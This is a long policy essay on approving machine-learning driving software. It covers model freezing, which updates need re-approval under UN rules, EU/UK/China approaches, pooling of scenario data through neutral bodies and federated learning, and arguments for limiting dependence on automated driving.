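Regulators had other worries that freezing did not remove. The British delegate said that systems built with machine learning are difficult to test, and later that provisions on training data were needed. Japan's delegate was concerned about what happens after deployment. OICA itself named "poisoned data" as a major problem. These are recordings that somebody has corrupted so that the model learns the wrong thing, and a freeze preserves whatever the model learned in training, including those errors.

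The forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) in June of that year. Under this text, manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment, and an update must not significantly modify a certified function unless certification resumes. The text is not binding. Its drafters had planned a resolution, but the working party retitled it a guidance document in January 2024 because it was not yet mature enough to be a resolution. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse the guidance document either.

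In March 2025, the forum set up its working group on AI in response to the UK and Germany's *AI* (2025). The EU's delegate insisted at the start that the group's guidance must not rule out binding requirements later. A year later, Sweden's delegate was still asking how approval authorities should assess AI.

One drawback of freezing a model is "concept drift", which the group lists among the dangers in operation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The world changes, and what the model learned goes out of date. If e-scooters spread through a city after the last training run, a frozen version may misjudge them until the next update. Regulators who insist on freezing therefore also need a quick way to approve replacements.

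### Which new versions need fresh approval

Industry and regulators thus largely agree that vehicles should run frozen versions, and that manufacturers may replace these versions with new ones. They disagree about how much a new version has to differ from the old one before an authority must review the system again.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets the procedure for updating vehicle software. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. For every update, it must determine and record whether the new software affects anything an authority has approved. If so, the manufacturer must get the approval extended, or obtain a new one, before sending out the update. An identification number shows which approved software a car is running. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or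 reach a safe state. Its user must be able to learn of an update before it runs.

Under this procedure, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update needs approval. An authority can inspect the records later, but by then the cars may have been running the new version for months. American companies have similar discretion in deciding whether an update counts as a recall.

Positions differ widely on which changes should require approval. OICA's 2022 statement would cover every new version of approval-relevant AI software. The 2024 UNECE text covers only significant changes to certified functions, and the Dutch plan to audit companies would exempt model updates altogether. American carmakers have asked regulators not to require full recertification for small adjustments to a system's operating conditions.

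Retraining makes it hard to define a "significant" change. When engineers edit hand-written code, they can point to the lines they changed and argue that the rest still works as before. Retraining can alter every weight in a network and leave the vehicle driving nearly the same on most roads, but it can also make it drive much worse in one rare situation. An authority therefore learns little from how much of the software has changed, and has to compare how the old and new versions drive.

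The UN has not yet settled the matter. In September 2026, "system updates and thresholds" was still on its list of work for the next phase of its rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The forum adopted two parallel rules on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers had feared that a vehicle developed for one market could not enter others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

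UN Regulation No. 185, which the forum considered in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers type approval of cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, from UNECE's *ADS* (2026), falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and leaves enforcement to each country.

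Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected. Countries that object will not have to apply it, and others may announce that they will start later. Regulation No. 26 has no objection period, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA explains that each signatory should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, and should explain why in writing if it finds that it cannot.

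The two rules contain few fixed tests. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This makes sense for a task as varied as driving, but it requires much more judgment from the examiner than measuring braking distance does.

The safety management system must cover the driving system's whole life, and auditors examine it, according to UN News (2026). Under draft guidance, authorities should verify, for example, that a company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and recognises the risks of its work, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. Authorities can check this from documents and interviews, but it is harder to establish whether the policy influences release decisions.

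According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must also submit a safety case. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer may compare its system with data on real drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour, and no method takes priority by default. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using different benchmarks.

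The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that the simulation results are credible, which partly addresses the worry about companies assessing their own work. The draft of Regulation No. 26 also allowed, but did not require, countries to run their own confirmatory tests.

After approval, the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences. A project by the British research body TRL, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, aims to specify the data regulators need to check whether a company's safety claims are borne out in use. Crashes are too rare to reveal every bad update quickly, so the European Commission is studying the warning signs that precede crashes.

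In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but the data came from human drivers, and an automated system that usually follows at a different distance might need different warning levels. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, even a good measure will produce many false alarms.

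Both rules are meant to work for any technology, so a neural network must meet the same general requirements as hand-written code. The draft did include a statement on AI, and in *ADS* (2025) the industry groups CLEPA and OICA asked regulators to clarify it. Specific provisions for end-to-end AI are part of the next phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029.

Regulators are still working out how to apply the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance on both rules went to the forum in November 2026, and its drafters hope for adoption in March 2027. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework", which seems fair.

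In *Global rules for automated vehicles announced*, researchers at the University of Warwick list "continuous learning from deployments" as one of the main ways the new rules differ from traditional vehicle rules. They mean that companies and authorities learn from what happens on the road. The cars themselves can keep running frozen versions of their software.

### A retrained braking model on its way to the road

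Suppose an approved system drives in towns at up to 60 km/h. Recordings from the fleet show that it brakes late for cyclists who emerge from behind parked vans, so the manufacturer retrains the braking model. The new version starts to brake 0.3 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, that gives the car about 4 more metres to stop, which may be enough to miss the cyclist.

In simulation, however, the new version brakes hard for no reason once every 8,000 km, compared with once every 20,000 km before. Braking like this could cause a rear-end collision.

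The manufacturer freezes the new version and records which data, labels and rewards produced it. Under its safety management system, its engineers assess the danger from false stops and compare the old and new versions in the same situations. They then revise the safety case. The claim about cyclists now has better evidence, but the claim that the car does not endanger traffic behind it is weaker and needs a new argument.

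The next step is to decide whether the new version needs re-approval under Regulation No. 156. It does, because braking for a cyclist is part of the driving task that the authority approved, and the comparison shows a clear change in when and how often the car brakes. The trigger is the manufacturer's finding, before release, that the new version significantly changes an approved function. The date of the retraining and the number of altered weights do not matter.

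The manufacturer now notifies the authority, which can extend the existing approval on the basis of the documents, ask for further tests or require a new approval. The authority might accept the earlier braking but demand fewer false stops, in which case the manufacturer would have to train the model further. Once the authority agrees, the manufacturer releases the new version, ideally to a small part of the fleet first, and monitors rear-end collisions as well as incidents involving cyclists.

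Other changes to the same model would lead to different results:

| What changes | Does it affect the approval? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs less computing power but brakes as before in every comparison | Probably not | The manufacturer records its reasons and releases the version |
| The car brakes earlier for hidden cyclists and makes more false stops | Yes | The authority decides whether to extend the approval, probably after more tests |
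| The system may now drive at up to 80 km/h | Yes, because the operating conditions change | The manufacturer supplies new evidence for an extension or a new approval |
| Each car adjusts its own braking after every trip | Yes, continually | The authority has no fixed version to approve |

The difficult cases lie between the top two rows. If false stops rose by only 5%, the manufacturer and the authority might disagree in good faith about whether the change was significant. Regulators could set a numerical limit for such measures, but a developer could then exceed it gradually through a series of changes that each stayed below it. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare every version with the last one they approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

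### Approval rules in the EU, the UK and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. For most uses, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park.

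The rules for valet parking are much more concrete than the UN's. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting any person or obstacle in its path. Testers place a small object behind a bend, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and check that the car stops. The authority sets the pass criteria and can add situations of its own. It could repeat these tests for each new version of the software. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest person or object the system has to recognise. A car park is also simple enough for officials to list most of what can happen in it, which nobody can do for a city.

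The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to these specialised rules, but when the Commission writes new ones, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on data quality and human oversight. Another provision of the Act suggests an answer to the threshold problem, although it does not govern vehicles directly. If the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning describes planned changes at the first assessment, changes within that plan need no new assessment. A carmaker could similarly agree in advance that its braking model may improve within stated limits. The authority would have to be confident that the limits covered side effects, such as false stops, as well as the intended improvement.

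The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation separate from type approval. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company that obtains the authorisation stays responsible while the vehicles are in use, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

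China has the strictest rule on updates. Since 2021, its industry ministry has required manufacturers to get approval before adding or changing automated driving functions through online updates. This largely avoids arguments about whether a change is significant, but the ministry has to deal with many more versions. China has also issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721:2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate told the UN forum that the country's regulation builds on the draft of Regulation No. 26 but adds more detailed provisions.

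### What approval costs in time

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main association of American carmakers, raised the most detailed objections. It supported adopting Regulation No. 26 but opposed a review before deployment in the United States. It complained that the draft set no deadline for a decision and provided no way to appeal. It also feared that extensive documentation would tie companies to old specifications and slow the frequent updates that improve their systems.

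Delay can cost lives when the new version is safer. Whether a review is still worthwhile depends on how often new versions are harmful and how good the reviewers are at finding out. A review prevents more crashes than it causes if

b × c × H > (1 − b) × D × s

Here b is the chance that a new version is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewers notice the harm, and H is the number of extra crashes a harmful version would cause before the manufacturer withdrew it. D is the length of the review in days, and s is the number of crashes a good version would prevent each day.

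Suppose that 5% of versions are harmful, reviewers catch half of them, and each would cause 40 extra crashes. A review then prevents one crash on average. If a good version prevents one crash every ten days, a 30-day review allows nearly three crashes that the new version would have prevented, so it does more harm than good. The review is worthwhile only if it takes ten days or less. If reviewers caught just one harmful version in ten, the limit would be about two days. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a slow authority is justified only if it is also very good at finding faults.

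In this formula, s is large for an urgent repair and close to zero for a comfort update. An authority could therefore let urgent repairs go out at once and examine them afterwards.

A gradual release makes H smaller because fewer cars run the harmful version before someone notices. Manufacturers can reasonably ask for a lighter review if they release to a few hundred cars first and monitor them well. Supporters of public approval may reply that such a release is an experiment on other road users, monitored by the manufacturer. An authority that received the same monitoring data would have less reason to object to it.

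### Who is qualified to judge

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft of Regulation No. 26 envisaged. The association also noted that the draft did not specify what qualifications auditors need or how often they should visit. It would prefer regulators to use their limited staff to monitor vehicles on the road and act when problems appear.

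The association speaks for companies that want less oversight, but ITF, which has no such interest, also sees a shortage of public expertise. Unlike the association, ITF concludes that public authorities should keep building knowledge and skills, especially for self-learning systems. Authorities would still need these skills if they audited companies instead of their products.

Countries can share the work, since an approval from one party to the 1958 agreement counts in the others. A small country need not employ its own specialists in neural networks, but it has to trust those of the authority that granted the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that receive an approval. The UK's delegate answered that they applied only to those that grant one. If some granting authorities are less demanding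 than others, manufacturers will have a reason to apply to those.

One proposal would have the same authority certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicle type. This might stop companies from getting each certificate from whichever authority grants it most easily. Manufacturers and suppliers objected in September 2026 that it would force them to have the same management system approved two or three times. Their objection has some merit, because repeated audits of one system would occupy specialists who are in short supply.

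The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also worried about trade secrets. A safety case reveals how a company designs and tests its system, and American courts can order the company to hand it over to people who sue. Confidentiality rules could protect the designs from competitors, but keeping the documents from injured people would be harder to defend, given how difficult it was for the Benavides family to obtain Tesla's data.

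### End-to-end models

End-to-end models are even harder to examine, because they may have no separate modules to inspect. An authority may then be unable to tell whether a car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist but planned badly.

Japan warned UN regulators about these systems in October 2026, less than four months after the forum adopted its rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegation also acknowledged that the systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in new places. It proposed that regulators identify the issues the systems raise, discuss whether they need separate requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. It did not propose a ban or any particular requirement.

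Supporters of approval can answer, as CLEPA did in 2021, that an authority can test behaviour without understanding how the network produces it. Examiners license human drivers this way. For an end-to-end model, the authority could repeat the same situation with small changes in light, speed or position and check for abrupt changes in the car's behaviour. It could also require the manufacturer to fully retest a model after retraining it, since nobody can show that changing how it responds to cyclists has not affected the rest of its behaviour.

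Such tests can show that a version brakes for the cyclists in the test. They are less helpful after a crash, because they cannot show whether a repair has removed the cause. An authority may then have to settle for knowing that the new version passes every test the old one failed, without knowing why. It also has to think of the right situations to test, and manufacturers hold most recordings of the unusual ones.

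## The case for pooling what vehicles learn under a neutral body

Supporters of pooling want recordings of unusual situations, or at least the lessons from them, to reach other companies and the public. Fleets collect these recordings on public roads, among people who never agreed to help train anyone's software. Supporters therefore argue that what one fleet learns about a danger should help protect everyone, and that a neutral body should collect this information and pass it on. The body could do this whether manufacturers or an authority decided which software to release.

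Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million km, and five companies each drive 2 million km a year. Each company alone would meet it about once in five years, but together they would meet it about once a year. If they share what they find, all five can train for the situation after the first encounter. Otherwise each has to wait for its own encounter, and some of those encounters may injure someone.

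### The Commission's catalogue and map

In Rule 18, the BMVI Ethics Commission advises companies to hand relevant scenarios to a central catalogue at a neutral body. The catalogue would help develop universal standards, including acceptance tests that a system must pass before it goes on the road. It would keep growing as manufacturers reported errors in their own systems. One idea was to collect cases in which a vehicle misread its surroundings and its automated mode switched off as a result. The Commission left open what information each entry should contain.

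Rule 8 concerns dilemmas in which a vehicle can spare one person only by harming another. The Commission thought programmers could not settle such cases in advance, so it wanted an independent public agency to systematically process the lessons afterwards. One name it suggested was a "Federal Bureau for the Investigation of Accidents Involving Automated Transport Systems".

The Commission's diagram of connected traffic shows where the catalogue would fit:

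| Part of the system | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| People | Drivers and vehicle keepers |
| Vehicle | Manufacturers, component suppliers, garages |
| Road infrastructure | Public sector |
| Communications infrastructure | Network operators |
| Direct links between vehicles | Manufacturers |
| Manufacturer's servers | Manufacturers, IT companies |
| Traffic management servers | Public sector and others |
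| Suppliers' servers | Component suppliers, providers of digital maps |
| Scenario catalogue | State-certified body |
| Neutral server for other services | IT companies |

Nearly all vehicle data go to the manufacturer's servers first, so the body running the catalogue would receive only what manufacturers chose to send. Parliament could change this by giving the servers to a neutral organisation, an option the Commission left open. That organisation could check for itself whether a company had withheld any data, but it would also have a record of almost every journey.

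### Learning from crashes as aviation does

The compulsory incident reports that ITF recommends would include times when the system disengages during tests, and near misses may be useful too. Companies would also describe what the system can do and how far it has driven. Without distances, the reports can mislead. For example, a company with 4 near misses with cyclists in 1 million km of town driving would have twice the rate of a company with 12 in 6 million km, despite reporting fewer.

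ITF also recommends following aviation, where formal procedures help everyone learn from an incident. Under international rules, air accident investigators aim only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Pilots also report mistakes that hurt nobody. In the United States, they send these reports to the space agency NASA because many were reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator, which can penalise them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Supporters of pooling want much the same arrangement for cars.

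The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already investigates some road crashes in this way. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Any developer could read the board's 2019 report and check its own software for the same gap. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021) notes that the board also criticised Uber's safety culture.

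The NTSB can only recommend changes, and it investigates few road crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to appoint inspectors specifically for incidents involving automated vehicles. Like air accident investigators, they are not there to establish blame.

Aviation is an imperfect model for cars. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a repair that works for one usually works for the others, but two robotaxi companies may share only the streets they use. Sharing a lesson also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the problem in time. Santoni de Sio recommends civil aviation as a model but also mentions the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The second crash came less than five months after the first, although pilots and regulators already knew about the faulty system.

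### Recordings, scenarios or model updates

Companies can share what they have learned in three forms. Suppose a fleet has trouble with cyclists who emerge from behind parked vans.

The fleet's owner could share the raw recordings from cameras, radar and lidar, and another developer could label them in its own way and run them through its own software. But the recordings show faces, number plates and front doors, and reveal which sensors the company uses and what it considers worth recording. At a meeting organised by ITF, one participant reported that removing faces and number plates made AI less reliable, because the images no longer resembled its training data. Replacing each face with a similar, invented one might solve this problem.

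The second option is an abstract scenario, which describes the situation in numbers. For example, a car drives at 50 km/h past a van parked at the kerb, and a cyclist travelling at 12 km/h emerges 18 metres ahead. Nobody can recognise the cyclist, and a developer can vary the speeds and distances in simulation. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that such scenarios do not depend on a system's technology. They can also help to estimate a system's overall risk R:

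R = e₁p₁s₁ + e₂p₂s₂ + … 

For each scenario, e is how often it occurs, p is the chance that the system crashes in it, and s is how severe the crash would be. Pooling is especially useful for e, because e depends mostly on the roads rather than on any company's software. Each developer can then find p and s for its own system in simulation.

Finally, companies could share changes to a model instead of data. This is federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues, researchers at Google, introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). A central server sends the same model to every participant. Each one trains it on its own recordings and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

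w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / n

Here w₁ is the first participant's value for a particular weight, n₁ is the number of recordings it trained on, and n is the total across all k participants. The server does this for every weight in the network and sends out the result for another round.

Suppose fleet A has 6,000 recordings and gets a value of 0.50 for one weight, fleet B has 3,000 and gets 0.80, and fleet C has 1,000 and gets 0.20. The new weight is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. If only fleet C drives in snow, its experience counts for a tenth of the average, and most of what it learned about snow may be lost. A catalogue would keep the snow scenario as a separate entry.

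Federated learning also requires every participant to use the same network design. That suits a manufacturer with many cars, or several manufacturers that license the same software, but competitors usually have different designs. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han also showed that someone who receives a model update can sometimes reconstruct the images used to compute it. To reduce this risk, participants can encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total, or add random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

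Cars can take part in federated learning without changing how they drive. CNPEN's *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), an opinion by France's national committee on digital ethics, rules out continuous learning during operation because it could make a vehicle unpredictable. A car could comply by training a copy of its model in the background while driving with the frozen version. The manufacturer would still have to test the model averaged from these copies before releasing it.

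### Who shares what in 2026

Existing databases mostly use abstract scenarios. One of the largest is Safety Pool, which WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, developed with the company Deepen AI. The World Economic Forum and a British government centre support it (Safety Pool, 2021). By its public launch in 2022, it had over 250,000 scenarios and more than 450 enrolled organisations, according to Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public*. The University of Warwick reports that a Chinese organisation, CATARC-ADC, has also joined.

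According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Safety Pool members earn credits for submitting scenarios, and the amount depends on how unusual and valid each one is. They can spend the credits on access to other scenarios.

Other databases include StreetWise in the Netherlands and ADScene in France. Their owners developed them separately and in different formats, which makes it harder to test systems on a large scale, according to *Real and synthetic scenarios generated for the development, training, virtual testing* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The EU project SUNRISE, which finished in August 2025, built an online platform, also described on CORDIS, that gives access to several databases from one place. Its successor, SYNERGIES, plans to connect Safety Pool, ADScene, StreetWise and material from several research projects, according to CCAM's *SYNERGIES*.

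A "federation layer" connects the databases, which stay with their owners. A user describes a system's operating conditions, and the layer searches each database for matching scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder add that SYNERGIES is developing measures of how well the results cover those conditions, and tools that document each search. An authority could then check how a manufacturer chose its tests.

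These databases rely largely on voluntary contributions, so a company could submit situations its software already handles and withhold those it still gets wrong. Safety Pool's credits reward companies for submitting unusual scenarios but not for disclosing failures.

Mandatory reports usually go to an authority instead of a shared database. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. However, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Manufacturers will also have to report serious occurrences under UN Regulation No. 185 once it takes effect.

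Germany has taken a step towards a public pool. Since 2021, the keeper of a driverless vehicle has had to store data such as position, speed, software version and weather, and give them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. The authority may share these data with researchers if the data do not identify anyone. These records could help explain crashes, but they don't give other manufacturers a collection of scenarios to train on.

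### Road users' claims over the data

Under Rule 15 of the BMVI Ethics Commission, keepers and users decide about their vehicle's data, and their consent is voluntary only if they have serious, practical alternatives. The Commission wanted governments to act early, before companies could establish their own practices as search engines and social networks had done. New vehicles should come with settings that block collection of data irrelevant to safety until the driver allows it.

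An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) that companies should not refuse service to people who decline to share data unnecessary for safe operation. Passengers who need a ride late at night in an unsafe area may have little choice. The group therefore wanted more flexible consent than "take it or leave it", as well as competition law that prevents monopolies.

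A user's consent doesn't protect pedestrians, whom a car may film without their knowledge. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest street signs or alerts on wearable devices to tell people when they enter an area where vehicles collect data. That might work for a small trial, but in a city full of camera-equipped cars, the alerts would hardly ever stop. They also want legal guidelines for cases where several people have claims over the same recording.

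The expert group nevertheless wanted data on crashes and near-crashes to be free and open, provided that this complied with privacy law. A neutral body could meet both aims by removing identifying details before publishing the data.

CNPEN described a conflict between a vehicle user's freedom of movement and the privacy of people nearby. It called for studies of how to protect the data, including anonymisation, deadlines for deletion and safeguards for transfers outside Europe. It also wanted users to control how their vehicle locks and moves, unless public authorities intervene for a precise purpose and within a specific legal framework.

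Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, someone who owns, rents or leases a connected car can obtain the data it generates and have the manufacturer send it to another party, such as a garage or, in principle, a scenario catalogue. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data, while EU data protection law covers personal data.

The Data Act is of limited use for pooling what fleets learn. It covers raw and pre-processed data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, but not what the company's algorithms infer from that data. It doesn't oblige a manufacturer to keep camera images that the car is designed to discard. A recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product, so a rival carmaker couldn't ask Tesla owners for recordings to train its own cars. Cyclists cannot use the Act to share a car's recording of their own near miss,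 because they are not users of the car.

### Trade secrets and sensors that do not match

Companies may be reluctant to share evidence even with the public whose roads they use. In August, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported an example in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. The Netherlands had approved Tesla's supervised driving system four months earlier and was urging the rest of the EU to accept it.

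Secrecy also affects projects set up to share data. In SYNERGIES, a research centre needed a confidentiality agreement before it could convert 100 hours of a manufacturer's driving data into the project's format, according to CORDIS. Contributors showed details of ADScene's design only to the task leader.

Supporters of pooling can answer that a company needs to share only what happened on the street, not how its software works. ITF similarly argues that lidar data for maps describe surroundings anyone can observe, so companies should compete on how well they analyse the data rather than on how much they collect. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, wants to make the safety of automated vehicles "pre-competitive".

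However, a company that has paid for millions of test kilometres would lose an advantage if its competitors received the results for free. Both dominant companies and start-ups therefore have a reason to withhold their data, and for a start-up that data may be its only lead. Credits give them some reason to contribute, but probably not enough to share their most valuable scenarios. The case for compulsory sharing is much stronger for serious incidents, because other people have already borne the risk.

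Crash investigators may need to look inside the software, so abstract scenarios would not be enough. ITF suggests that an independent regulator or another third party could manage the investigation and reveal only what safety requires. This would protect most trade secrets, as long as the investigators did not later work for a competitor.

Differences between sensors are another obstacle. A lidar on the roof of a robotaxi records a street differently from a camera behind a windscreen, so a developer that relies on cameras can make little direct use of the lidar recording. With an abstract scenario, however, it can recreate the situation in simulation and calculate what its own cameras would have recorded.

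Abstraction can also remove the cause of the danger. CNPEN recounts that in May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road ahead because its sensors failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. A scenario that recorded only the positions and speeds of both vehicles would describe an ordinary crossing lorry. Developers would also need to know the trailer's colour, the light and the sun's angle. The body running the catalogue would therefore have to keep the original recording, or ask the manufacturer to keep it, until engineers understood the failure.

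### Tests that developers know in advance

The Commission wanted the same catalogue to help companies learn and to supply acceptance tests. These purposes conflict, because a system trained on a test scenario may pass it without driving any better elsewhere. ITF warns of this and recommends that authorities continually update and randomise their tests.

A neutral body could publish the type of situation but keep the exact values secret. For example, developers would know that a cyclist might emerge from behind a van at 8 to 25 km/h and at a distance of 10 to 40 metres. On the day of the test, the examiner would choose the values at random and change the light or the type of van. Developers could prepare only by teaching their systems to handle the whole range, which is the aim of the test.

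The body could also hold back some new scenarios for a few months. That would make the tests harder to prepare for, but it would leave the operators of other fleets unaware of a known danger. If the danger is serious, the delay would be hard to justify, and it makes more sense to release the scenario immediately and test with variations of it.

Neither method helps with situations nobody has recorded yet. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". They recommend testing both common and difficult situations to show how a system performs across all its operating conditions.

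### Central data and surveillance

Pooling could create a detailed record of people's movements. Santoni de Sio discusses a 1995 article by the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who argued that people have some privacy even in public because different observers see them at different times and places. A neighbour may see someone leave home, and a stranger may see the same person enter a clinic, but neither knows the whole journey. A central store of recordings from every fleet could link the two sightings. CNPEN warned that data collection by automated vehicles could gradually lead to permanent, widespread surveillance.

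Rule 13 of the BMVI Ethics Commission concerns a more extreme form of centralisation, in which one system connects and controls all motor vehicles, as in rail and air traffic. The Commission could not say whether this would ever be possible or sensible. It considered this ethically questionable unless the system could reliably rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. In its view, greater safety and convenience would not justify the loss of freedom. The Commission also described an alternative in which each vehicle drives safely using only the information it collects and stores itself.

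Supporters of pooling can reply that a scenario catalogue needs far less information than central traffic control, which has to know where each vehicle is and where it is going. A developer training its software to handle hidden cyclists doesn't need the cyclist's name or the date, and often doesn't need the street name. A federation layer reduces the risk further by leaving the databases with their owners instead of combining them.

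Raw recordings are harder to protect. Even without a name, a series of times and places can identify a person, because few other people travel between the same home and workplace. A neutral body could delete most recordings once it had extracted the scenarios, but investigators might need to keep those of serious crashes for years. Parliament would have to decide who may see them and for how long, and whether the police may use them for anything other than investigating the crash.

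## The case for limiting dependence on automated driving

Manufacturers, approval authorities and neutral bodies all control the vehicle from outside, while the people inside rarely have a say in what its software has learned. Supporters of limits on dependence want these people to keep the power to overrule the vehicle during a trip and a practical way to travel without it.

People who want to limit dependence on automated driving can accept that software drives as well as people do, because their main concern is problems that nobody has discovered yet. A company may start selling its passengers' travel records, an authority may approve a bad version, or fares may triple once the last taxi driver has retired. People who can still drive, or catch a bus with a driver, can stop using the system until someone fixes the problem. The company also has a reason to treat them well, because they can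 leave. Once the skills and alternatives are gone, rebuilding them could take years. Keeping them costs money even when nothing goes wrong, as insurance does.

### The Commission's arguments

The BMVI Ethics Commission asked whether the law should require people to use automated driving if it proved safer than human driving. It answered that the freedom to use a technology includes the freedom not to use it. It argued that compulsion would severely restrict people's opportunities for development, including the enjoyment of driving, and that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify this. However, the Commission also held in its Rule 6 that society may have an ethical duty to introduce highly automated systems if they prevent harm.

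Rule 6 also calls "practical inescapability" ethically questionable if it makes people submit to the demands of technology. This covers pressure even where no law requires automated driving. If insurers tripled premiums for people who drive themselves, carmakers stopped fitting steering wheels and the last ordinary taxi firm closed, people could still legally refuse automated driving, but few could do so in practice. The Commission saw a similar danger in "pay as you drive" insurance, which looks voluntary but can put strong pressure on drivers.

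The Commission thought that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable choices, such as exceeding an advisory speed limit. It rejected any ethical rule that always puts safety before freedom, and wanted democratic decisions to weigh the two. It therefore distinguished warnings from commands. A car may remind a tired driver to take a break, but a car that won't start until the driver has rested is more like a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine. The Commission first suggested that legislators might allow some such commands, but then called them incompatible with human autonomy. EU law requires new cars to have a system that warns drivers about speeding or slows the car, but this isn't a command in the Commission's sense because drivers can override it.

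Another argument is that people who rely on automated driving may lose the ability to drive. Driving, like surgery, needs constant practice, and the Commission feared that high automation could make the loss of such abilities irreversible. A steering wheel and the legal right to use it are of little help to someone who last drove ten years ago. How quickly drivers lose their skills is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that they eventually lose them.

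The Commission was more permissive about societal dependence. Modern societies already rely on complex systems for food, information, health care and energy. Digital traffic control would add another system that could fail by accident or be hacked. The Commission thought the benefits could justify this added dependence as long as the risks were low. It wanted manufacturers and the state to strengthen cyber security. Under Rule 14, automated driving is unjustifiable if attacks could do enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport.

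### Why the permissive view is hard to combine with the rest

The Commission would not let safety gains outweigh a person's freedom to refuse automation, but it let similar gains outweigh the vulnerability of a whole society. Yet a society's dependence on automation can make refusal impossible. Suppose robotaxis carry 95% of a town's passengers and almost never fail. The risk is low, so the town passes the Commission's test. But the bus company has closed for lack of passengers, and few young people have learned to drive. Robotaxis have become practically inescapable, which Rule 6 warns against, even though no law forced anyone to use them.

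The term "low" risk is also ambiguous. A failure expected once in 50 years adds little to the average annual risk, but it could strand a city that no longer has enough drivers. The Commission did not say how low the risk had to be or who should judge it.

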